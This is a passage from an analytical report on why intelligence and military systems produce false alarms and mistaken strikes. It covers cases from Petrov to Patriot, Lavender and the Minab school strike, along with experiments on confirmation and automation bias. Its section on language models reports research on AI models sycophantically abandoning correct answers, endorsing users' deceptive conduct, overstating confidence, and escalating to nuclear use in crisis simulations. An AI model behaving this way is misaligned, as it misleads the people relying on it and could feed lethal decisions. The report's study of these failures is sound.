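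The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was more dangerous, partly because Soviet pilots had shot down a Korean airliner weeks earlier and relations with Washington were very bad. A new satellite system indicated one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he later admitted that he had never been certain. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust.

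Independent sensors were the main safeguard in 1979 and 1980, since a fault in a display computer could not make missiles appear on a distant radar screen. The consequences of launching were also a reason to wait. A ship that shoots down an attacker saves itself, but a government that launches nuclear missiles on warning does not stop those already coming. It saves only the weapons it would otherwise have lost, while a mistaken launch starts a nuclear war. If a mistaken launch would do 99 times as much harm as waiting during a real attack, launching is justified only when the probability of a real attack is above 99%.

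This record is only partly reassuring. A 1980 Senate inquiry by Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart counted 147 occasions in 18 months when officers had to evaluate an ambiguous warning, so the system regularly produced false alarms that people rejected. But if one of them had led to war, there might have been no survivors to count it. Petrov's reasoning also depended on the small number of missiles, and would not have helped him if the fault had shown 500.

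### What separates the cases

The table compares the *Vincennes* and al-Shifa with al-Kibar and the nuclear alarms.

| Case | Time to decide | Independent evidence | Dissent | Recent miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Under four minutes | One transponder reading; the ship's altitude data contradicted the fighter theory | One officer suggested an airliner; the captain of the *Sides* did not pass on his view | The *Stark*, 14 months earlier |
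| al-Shifa, 1998 | 13 days | One soil sample, with other claims partly inferred from it | McCarthy and Reno | The embassy bombings |
| al-Kibar, 2007 | About five months | Interior photographs, satellite images and a known reactor design | American doubts about a weapons purpose | None; the recent error was the false positive about Iraqi weapons |
| Nuclear alarms, 1979–1983 | Minutes | Separate sensors that showed no attack | The duty officers themselves | None |

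Lack of time alone does not explain the mistakes. The officers facing the nuclear alarms had minutes and judged them correctly, while Clinton's advisers had 13 days and were probably wrong about al-Shifa. Time helps if someone uses it to obtain evidence that could change the decision, but the advisers did not get a second soil sample.

The clearest difference between the mistaken actions and the false alarms caught in time is the use of independent evidence. In each mistaken case, the evidence looked more varied than it was because people repeated one reading or built inferences on one source. The *Vincennes* is a partial exception, since its computers held good data that the key officers did not read. In 1979 and 1980, procedures required the missile-warning officers to check the sensors.

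Someone dissented in nearly every case, so little can be inferred from the existence of dissent alone. Its effect depended on the dissenter's role. Petrov's superiors were waiting for his report, while McCarthy was advising people who could overrule her. Carlson stayed silent, but if the *Vincennes* had needed his agreement before firing, his doubts would have been an additional safeguard.

The *Vincennes* and al-Shifa mistakes both followed a failure to stop an attack, as did the Kabul strike. In an earlier case, North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950 and the Chinese and Soviet intervention that autumn surprised the CIA. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Rewards of Being Wrong*, American officials then moved up the date at which they expected a Soviet attack. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, put it eight months away, and he and others talked of a preemptive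 nuclear strike. The United States expanded its forces instead, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

According to Tetlock and Mellers, the easiest lesson for an agency after a public failure is not to repeat its last mistake. If that mistake was a missed threat, the agency lowers its threshold for raising an alarm without getting any better at telling real threats from false ones. As with the suspect site in the first section, this catches more real threats but makes each alarm less reliable. The adjustment can also go the other way, as it may have when Bush was cautious over al-Kibar four years after the invasion of Iraq.

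Mistaken strikes seem to be more common after major intelligence misses, but nobody has tested this properly. A proper test would start with a list of major misses, chosen without regard to what followed, and compare the count of mistaken strikes after each one with the count in calmer periods. Without such a list, misses that led to no overreaction go unnoticed. An attack can also be real evidence that another is coming, in which case a lower threshold for striking and a higher estimate of the danger may both be reasonable.

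The earlier missed threats were poor evidence for the later suspicions. The embassy bombings showed that al-Qaeda could attack again, but they were not evidence about a factory in Khartoum. The attack on the *Stark* was weaker evidence still, since it was an Iraqi pilot's mistake but made American captains quicker to fire on aircraft from Iran.

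## Experiments on confirmation and trust in automated warnings

Inquiries into mistaken strikes cannot rerun events with one factor changed. Nobody knows whether the sailor on the *Vincennes* who reported that the aircraft was descending would have done so if no one had mentioned an F-14. Experimenters can answer such questions because they choose who receives a hint, a method or a machine, and they know the right answer. But participants are often students, the tasks take minutes, and nobody dies if they are wrong, so these experiments are better evidence of which way people err than of how often.

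### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies' best-known remedy for confirmation bias is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst lists the possible explanations in columns and the evidence in rows, then rates how consistent each item is with each explanation. The analyst drops items that fit every explanation equally well and adds up only the inconsistent ratings. The explanation with the least evidence against it ranks as most likely.

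ACH ignores supporting evidence to stop analysts from collecting support for a favourite theory, since the same evidence often supports several theories. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, show how this can go wrong with a case in which four items strongly support one explanation and a fifth strongly contradicts it. A rival explanation has one item weakly in its favour, one weakly against it and three that are neutral. ACH prefers the rival because it ignores the four items of strong support. A single report rarely refutes the claim that a country is building a weapon in the way that a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. ACH also has no step for considering base rates.

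The United States made structured techniques of this kind mandatory in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Iraqi weapons estimates, though almost nobody had tested them. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports one of the few trials with working analysts. The researchers randomly assigned 50 trainees at a British intelligence organisation, with about 14 months' experience on average, to half a day of training in the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) or to no training until after the test.

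The analysts had to decide which tribe a man belonged to after he was captured at random in a fictional region with four tribes, two friendly and two hostile. They knew each tribe's share of the population, twelve of the man's traits (such as his age group and languages), and how common each trait was in each tribe. By Bayes' rule, his most probable tribe was the hostile Conda, at 46%.

| | Trained in ACH | Not trained |
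|---|---|---|
| Identified all twelve facts | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered which facts told the tribes apart | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked whether other assumptions would change the answer | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

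The trained analysts did more of what a careful reader would want, but they were no more accurate. Both groups did only slightly better than random guessing, which would succeed a quarter of the time. With so few participants, the result is compatible with ACH raising or lowering the success rate by about 25 percentage points, so it does not prove the method is useless.

Neglecting base rates probably mattered most. An analyst who weighs the twelve facts perfectly but treats the four tribes as equally common will conclude that the man most likely belongs to the hostile Acanda, with a probability of 36%, although only 5% of the population does. The analyst will also put the chance that he is hostile at 69%, when it is really 54%. This is the same mistake as trusting the pilot in the first section who reported a Cambodian fighter, and the ACH-trained analysts were more likely to make it.

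Mandel and colleagues scored the probabilities that the same 50 analysts gave. Those trained in ACH were better at judging which facts were useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate and less consistent with one another.

Other researchers tested the version of ACH taught by Britain's Cabinet Office, using a scenario adapted from American intelligence about Iraqi weapons. ACH made no statistically significant difference to how many participants showed confirmation bias or how much the bias affected their analysis. The experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a large benefit, but less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium one. A review of six experiments on ACH concluded that it had little or no overall benefit and might do harm, though parts of it could be useful.

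### How strong is confirmation bias among analysts?

The case for ACH depends on analysts being strongly prone to confirmation bias, and the evidence for this is mixed. In the tribe experiment, the researchers could classify the methods of 20 of the untrained analysts. Sixteen weighed evidence both for and against each tribe, and the other four counted only supporting evidence.

In a later test, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets chose between explanations in problems that showed which evidence they were using. About 66% balanced supporting and contradicting evidence, 19% relied on supporting evidence, and 15% relied on contradicting evidence, as analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) recommends. When the researchers changed the credibility of the sources, 98% of those who balanced the evidence changed their answer accordingly, as did 73% of those who relied on supporting evidence.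 Only a third of those who relied on contradicting evidence did so, though there were just nine of them.

University students and staff did worse on one of the same problems, with 57% relying on supporting evidence alone. Experiments on students may therefore exaggerate the bias of trained analysts. Participants were also less likely to rely on supporting evidence alone when the matrix listed the explanations in rows rather than in columns, as ACH does. Rows let them read all the evidence about one explanation in a single line.

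These experiments gave participants all the evidence at once, and the tribe experiment even specified that the captive had taken a truth serum. Real evidence arrives piece by piece, often after someone has named a suspect. Dhami and colleagues describe an earlier test of this situation, in which 24 people saw evidence that first favoured one explanation and later another. The more confident participants were in their initial explanation, the more they thought the new evidence supported it. ACH reduced this effect in people with no experience of analysis but not in experienced analysts, who had shown less of it to begin with. It did not make either group more willing to change their minds.

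Working in a group does not reliably reduce confirmation bias either. In a test with nine three-student teams, all using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), the bias appeared in every kind of team but was stronger when members began with similar beliefs. A second reader who already shares the suspicion is a weaker safeguard than an equally competent reader who does not.

### Asking whether a threat is real

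The way an official asks a question can also bias the answer toward a threat. Friedman tested this in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, the survey described in the previous section, by randomly giving officials one of two opposite versions of each question. For example, one version asked for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other asked for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100%, but across 280 pairs of questions they added up to 110%, and they exceeded 100% in 244 of the pairs.

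On average, then, officials judged whatever statement they were shown about five percentage points too likely to be true. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, and that they tend to agree with what they are asked to consider. An error of five points matters little for a probability near 50%, but if the effect were the same size for rare threats, which the experiment does not establish, an official who should put a threat at 1% would put it at 6%.

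About two-thirds of the Dutch analysts also gave two rival explanations probabilities that added up to more than 100%, but Mandel and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which analysts' probabilities for such pairs added up to less than 100%.

Friedman recommends asking about several explanations at once. In 2002 American analysts debated whether Iraq's aluminium tubes were for uranium centrifuges. The tubes were for conventional rockets. If the analysts had divided 100% among centrifuges, rockets and other uses, raising the probability of one would have meant lowering another. But listing alternatives is not enough if analysts estimate each one separately. In the tribe experiment, analysts who judged the tribes individually gave probabilities whose total was too high.

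### When real threats become rare

People who screen large numbers of passengers, phones or bank transfers almost never see a real threat. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) studied how rarity affects people's standards in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. In their first experiment, participants looked at a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and said whether each was blue. For some participants, the share of blue dots fell from half to 6% partway through, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same shift occurred even when the researchers warned participants about the change, told them to be consistent or paid them for it.

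The same pattern appeared with computer-generated faces. As threatening faces became rare, people began to call more neutral faces threatening. When unethical research proposals became rare, participants rejected more ambiguous ones. People in both experiments seemed to judge each case partly by comparison with recent ones, so when the worst cases became rare, they judged milder ones more harshly.

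The effect could greatly reduce the value of each alarm. Suppose a screener examines 10,000 people, ten of whom are real threats, and catches nine. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the screener also flags about 100 harmless people, so about 8% of the flags are correct. If the screener's idea of suspicious behaviour widens until the false-positive rate is 3%, the screener flags about 300 harmless people, and only about 3% of the flags are correct. Only the screener's standard has changed, but the office now has nearly three times as many flags that appear to show threats are common.

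In visual search, rare targets seem to lead to more misses instead of more false positives. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, because they had become quicker to say that nothing was there.

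*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) largely reconciled the two results. As targets grew rare, people who were told after each answer whether they had been right became more reluctant to report a target, while people who got no feedback became more willing to report one. Airport screeners can get feedback if their equipment inserts artificial images of weapons, but intelligence analysts seldom learn whether a suspect was harmless. If the laboratory result carries over to analysts, they will count more things as threats as real threats become rarer.

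Participants see hundreds of simple dots on a screen in a session, whereas an analyst may study one suspect for weeks and have written criteria. Fixed criteria could limit the drift in judgment, though they often include terms such as "suspicious movement" whose meaning can widen unnoticed.

### Following a machine into error

Automated warnings can reduce the problem of drifting standards because a machine applies the same threshold to every case, but they may also lead people to check less. Automation bias can cause an error of omission, when someone misses a problem because the machine gave no alert, or an error of commission, when someone acts on a mistaken alert or instruction. In a warning system, the first usually leaves a real threat undetected, while the second leads a person to act on a false positive.

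Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had 80 students fly a simple simulated aircraft while watching a set of gauges. Half of the students had an automated aid that prompted them when something needed attention. They were told that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

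Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found in *Automation Bias* that professional airline pilots made errors similar to those of students in laboratory experiments. In one simulated flight, the automated system falsely reported an engine fire while the other instruments showed a normal engine. Pilots shut the engine down, and some later remembered supporting signs that had not been there. Their false memories resemble the scenario fulfillment that investigators suspected aboard the *Vincennes*, but here the researchers controlled the instruments and knew what the pilots had seen.

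The 65% figure comes from a situation designed to make the aid fail while participants had other work to do, so it does not mean that operators generally follow two out of three false alarms. The result is still worrying because the contrary evidence was accurate and in plain view. Intelligence officers checking a machine's suggestion usually have less evidence than a row of working gauges provides.

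More accurate machines can also make people less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Checking an aid that has been right 500 times in a row seems like a waste of effort. A more accurate aid may make fewer errors, but people are more likely to miss each one.

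### Distrusting a machine that is right

People also reject useful advice from machines, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had watched a forecasting model make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that ordinary people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. But American national security professionals in the same research relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

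Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tried to explain when people rely too much on automated advice and when they reject it. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft in a military scenario and received advice from either a human or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were inclined to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also varied with the difficulty of the task, general trust in AI, and whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent.

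This pattern suggests that a short introduction to AI could make some officers worse, by giving them confidence without knowledge of the system's faults. But the researchers did not randomly assign how much people knew about AI. People who know a great deal also differ in education, age and occupation, so the survey cannot show that teaching someone about AI would move them along the curve.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same test in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were similar in age and education. Participants identified a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's, although Kahn and colleagues had proposed that officers might over-rely on machines because they expect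 to fight at high speed and may not understand AI's faults.

The result is encouraging, but it does not show that military training caused the difference. The cadets chose to attend West Point, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. The cadets also took it at least two years after the public did, by which time AI chatbots had become far more common. They answered as students in an introductory international relations course, without the fatigue, noise and pressure from a superior for an answer that they would face in combat.

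Kahn and colleagues misdescribe the *Vincennes* case when they offer it as an example of algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the airliner and that the crew rejected its answer, but Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so the crew had no identification to reject. The crew erred partly by failing to use good instruments and partly by trusting a single cue too much.

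### Telling good reliance from bad

These findings conflict partly because researchers count different things as bias. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time on questions with two equally likely answers, and an independent adviser is right 80% of the time. When they disagree, the adviser is right 63% of the time. The best policy is to follow the adviser, even though the person will give up a correct answer in 37% of the disagreements. A researcher who looked only at those cases would see automation bias, while one who looked at people who kept their own answers would see algorithm aversion.

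Operators have more reason to doubt each warning when threats are rare. In the first section, even a good source's flags were correct only 15% of the time when 1% of sites held weapons. But after a long run of false alarms, operators may start to ignore the system altogether and miss a real threat. Many laboratory tasks use far more frequent targets, so they can show how people weigh advice but not how they would treat a stream of mostly false alarms.

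The pilots and students in the cockpit experiments also had several things to monitor, while the survey participants had only a single picture to look at. The automation was useful in the cockpit because it let people stop watching some of those things. Errors of omission are therefore more likely in a control room than a survey would suggest.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. Combinations tended to help where the human alone was better than the machine, perhaps because such people could tell when to ignore it. The experiments covered many fields and few resembled military work, but they are evidence against assuming that a human reviewer will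 catch a machine's mistakes.

### Language models as advisers

Unlike a radar or a classifier, a language model is often told what its user suspects. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that five AI assistants tended to adjust their answers toward the user's stated opinion and often abandoned correct answers when challenged. Those models are now obsolete, but the researchers traced part of the problem to a training method that newer models also use, in which people rate the answers and sometimes prefer a convincing one that agrees with them to a correct one that does not.

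The tendency persisted in later models. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with a model. Those who got the flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they trusted the model more. Personal conflicts are very different from military targeting, but in both cases someone gives a one-sided account of another person's behaviour and asks whether their own reading is justified.

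Agreement of this kind adds little evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks a suspicion about a site has a 49% chance of being right, as in the first section, and tells a model about it. If the model would agree 95% of the time when the suspicion is right and 70% of the time when it is wrong, its agreement should raise the probability only to 56%. An analyst who treats the agreement as an independent second source will arrive at a much higher probability.

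Language models can also make their users too confident. In *Large Language Models are Overconfident and Amplify Human Bias* (2025), Sun, Li and colleagues gave five models reasoning problems with known answers and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The models overestimated this probability by 20% to 60%. People who saw a model's answer became more accurate, but their overconfidence more than doubled. An official who acts once their confidence reaches a set level could therefore receive better information and still act too readily. These were general reasoning problems, and an analyst working from classified reports might respond differently.

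In some crisis simulations, researchers have let language models make the decisions. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five models, now several generations old, play the governments of fictional countries. All five escalated in hard-to-predict ways. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. About 95% of the games involved tactical nuclear weapons, though all-out nuclear attack was rare. No model chose to give in or withdraw, though some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

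The effect of the deadline is the most relevant finding, since a belief that time is running out is a common reason to strike first. But each model faced a real opponent that could attack it, so Payne's games test how models behave in a confrontation rather than whether they would mistake a harmless neighbour for an enemy. The models also had nothing to lose, and newer versions have replaced all three. A more direct test would give models an ambiguous warning with a known base rate, vary whether the user sounds convinced, and count how often they recommend an attack on a country that is not preparing one.

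### Remedies

Some simple measures have worked better than analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Friedman gave 689 officials a two-minute explanation, with a graph, of how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who did not see it (lower is better). Almost all of the improvement came from greater caution. But the trained group still scored worse than someone who always answers 50%, and nobody retested the officials later, so the effect may have faded.

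Games may reduce confirmation bias for longer. Dhami and colleagues cite research in which a single session of a video game reduced it for at least two months. The game measured players' biases and gave them personal feedback. Another inexpensive method is to ask people how they would have judged the same evidence if it had pointed the other way. This made them less likely to dismiss evidence against their view.

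Statistical correction requires no change from the analysts. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%. The analysts had worked separately, so their mistakes partly cancelled out. Averaging would help much less if the analysts had all read the same mistaken report or had already agreed on an answer.

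Remedies for automation bias have had uneven results. In experiments by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues published in 2000, training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Adding a second crew member reduced neither, so requiring two people to approve the same machine recommendation may not prevent such errors. Holding students accountable for their accuracy or overall performance reduced errors. Telling airline pilots they were accountable made no significant difference, but pilots who felt personally responsible for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer mistakes.

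Requiring people to think before they see the machine's answer has also helped. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait or ask for it. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than people who immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation. But participants liked the most effective designs least. A commander under time pressure would probably like them even less, and a rule that operators must make their own judgment first is easy to drop when the number of alerts rises.

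## Automated targeting and identification in combat

Investigators of a mistake in combat have to work out whether a machine misread what was in front of it, whether people had given it a wrong fact, and who stopped checking. Both the answers and the quality of the evidence differ between the Patriot air-defence system in Iraq in 2003, a program called Lavender that Israeli officers describe using in Gaza, and the American strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab in February 2026. Official inquiries examined the Patriot shootdowns. Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from anonymous officers whose army contradicts them, and most public knowledge of Minab comes from leaks about an inquiry that the Pentagon has not published.

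### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is a US Army system of radars, computers and missile launchers that protects troops and bases from aircraft and missiles. Its computer sorts each radar track into a category, such as aircraft or ballistic missile, mainly by how the object flies. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires at any track that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it. The designers included the automatic mode because a ballistic missile can arrive within minutes of appearing on the radar, and a crew facing a barrage would have no time to consider each missile.

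On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border tracked a British Tornado bomber returning to base. The battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile (a type that homes in on radars) heading for the battery. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic identification query. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

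A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, thought the Tornado's transponder had probably failed. It also blamed the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which were broad enough to cover many types Iraq did not have, and the crew's training, which had not prepared them to recognise false alarms. As on the *Vincennes*, the lack of a reply was treated as evidence that the aircraft was hostile, although a friendly aircraft could easily have failed to reply.

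Eleven days later Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 fighter near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the computer showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Scharre (2018) describes the sequence in *Army of None*. Crews were by then keeping their launchers on standby as a precaution. When the false missile appeared, a commander ordered the launchers to "ready". He had not ordered them to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready.

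The machine therefore misidentified both aircraft. The Tornado's attackers accepted its classification and chose to fire, while in the F/A-18 case someone changed a setting without realising that this amounted to a decision to fire.

*Patriot System Performance* (Defense Science Board, 2005), by a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, judged that Patriot had done well against its intended targets, since crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and probably destroyed them all. Including the two friendly aircraft, crews engaged eleven targets, of which two were false positives. The board criticised the poor exchange of data between air-defence units, identification equipment that had already performed badly in exercises, and procedures that left most of the work to software that crews had learned to trust.

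These weaknesses were much more dangerous because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, or roughly 4,500 for each missile that Patriot engaged. At that ratio, even a system that detects every missile will raise more false alarms than real ones unless it mistakes fewer than one friendly flight in 4,500 for a missile. If it mistakes one in 500, it raises 82 false alarms and nine real ones, so only about 10% of its alarms are correct.

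The error rate must be even lower when several batteries track the same flight, because each one is another chance to make a mistake. The board estimated that there were millions of possible encounters between Patriot units and friendly aircraft. With two million encounters, the break-even error rate is about one in 220,000. Crews did not fire at every false track, so the share of wrong launches was probably well below the share of wrong alarms.

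The automatic mode suited the war the Army had bought the system to fight. In a barrage of 200 missiles with 500 friendly flights in the air, a computer that mistakes one flight in 500 for a missile raises about one false alarm for every 200 real ones, so firing automatically is reasonable. Over Iraq, the system could not reach the positive predictive value that this policy required.

Hawley (2017), a psychologist who studied the Patriot missile system for the Army over several decades, argued in *Patriot Wars* that automation had turned operators into supervisors of a process that seldom seemed to require their intervention. People supervise such processes badly because their attention fades when nothing happens. The Army had also taught crews to trust the system without giving them enough expertise to notice when it was wrong. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more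 control. If Hawley is right, more control would achieve little without much better training, because an operator who can't judge a radar track will tend to approve whatever the computer suggests.

### Lavender in Gaza

Unlike Patriot, which classifies objects by how they fly, Lavender classifies people by how they live and communicate, according to officers who used it. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said that the program gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned the characteristics of known members, such as being in a chat group with a militant or changing phones often, and looked for other people who shared them.

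The army chose the score above which a person became a target, and lowering it added people to the list. The officers said the list contained 37,000 people at its peak. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes one of them saying he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human". At that pace, one person could go through the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

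According to Abraham, officers used those 20 seconds mainly to check that the target was a man, because the armed groups do not have women in their military wings. This check removes women from the list but misses nearly every wrongly flagged man. The army did not require officers to examine the underlying intelligence. A second program, "Where's Daddy?", signalled when a marked man had entered his home, where the air force often bombed him with his family. Officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

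The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a few hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that 90% were correct, after which the army approved the program for general use. If the same rate applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people on the list were not militants. In a population of about 2.2 million, that is a low false-positive rate, roughly one harmless resident in 600, but each wrong flag could lead to the bombing of a home.

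The 90% figure is also uncertain. The staff who checked the names presumably used much of the same intelligence as the program, so they could have repeated its mistakes. The officers told Abraham that Lavender sometimes picked out police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or had acquired his old phone. A sample taken at one cut-off also does not show how accurate the list was at a lower one, and the officers said that commanders kept demanding more targets and that the cut-off changed.

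The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently under the army's rules and international law. Abraham pointed to a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University in which an officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, described software that found dangerous people by their similarity to known militants. The lecture is hard to reconcile with the army's denial that it used such a system. However, the officer presented the software as an aid to intelligence staff, which fits the army's statement that analysts had to examine each target. The main disagreement is therefore about how much review took place, and the evidence on that is the testimony of six anonymous people who largely agree with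 one another.

Later reporting has supported parts of their account. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order on the first day of the war had let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike, which matches the figure the officers gave Abraham. In 2025 an Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that a system had counted a spreadsheet of about 1,000 school pupils sitting their final exams as evidence against the pupils.

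In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that a classified army database listed about 8,900 militants as dead or probably dead that May, when Gaza's health authorities had counted about 53,000 dead. The army disputed the figures. Even if they are correct, Lavender's error rate cannot be calculated from them, because most of the other dead may have been bystanders whom nobody had marked. The hand-checked sample remains the only published measure of the program's accuracy.

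### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The justification for the war was disputed, but the strike on the school resulted from a narrower mistake, the misidentification of one building.

Sources disagree about the number of dead. Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation the newspaper carried in September, gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis, gives 156, including 120 children. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, gives more than 170, and Iranian state media eventually reported 168. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) counts at least 157.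 According to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, Airwars has identified 157 victims by name and accepts that as many as 168 people may have died. Many bodies were unrecognisable, and for months there was no public list of names.

The school building had once been part of a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites satellite images showing that a wall separating it from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, images showed painted walls and a soccer pitch. The school also had a website and had been visible online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

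American records still described the site as a military facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. A US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school, which is a far stronger warning than a note about new walls. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the main database, MIDB, as a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual entries and whose automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry.

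The record was probably accurate when first made, and became false as the site changed. This is a form of layering in which uncertainty grows with time. In 2026 the record still had its original authority, although it was old enough to need rechecking.

Several later steps could have exposed the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, Semafor, 2026) describes a review in the last day or two before an attack, when staff who notice something odd can request a computer comparison of old and new images. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) cites a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about old intelligence.

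| Possible check | What happened | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| No-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites | Out of date; staff cuts had stopped work on it | Associated Press |
| Alerts to verify old intelligence again | Officials ignored them for "expediency", three sources said | The New Arab |
| Target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence | Unclear whether anyone requested it | The Decoder |
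| Comparison of old and new satellite images | Unclear whether anyone requested it | Albergotti |
| Review by specialists in preventing civilian harm, customary but not mandatory | Did not happen | Los Angeles Times |

The last of these checks had become rare. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm, and the team at Central Command, the headquarters that ran the attack, had shrunk from ten people to one. Officials told Bloomberg that commanders had also decided to leave the specialists out of the planning. The officials could not say whether specialists reviewing the plan would have raised questions about the school.

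### Maven and the competing explanations

The dispute centres on the Maven Smart System, software that Palantir makes for the American military. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. Maven now combines more than 150 sources of data in a single display, and since late 2024 it has included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. According to Klare, commanders can use the combined system to list possible targets by type, rank them by importance, and get suggestions for which unit and weapon to use. Before the attack on Iran, planners entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and the site appeared among the recommended targets for the first day.

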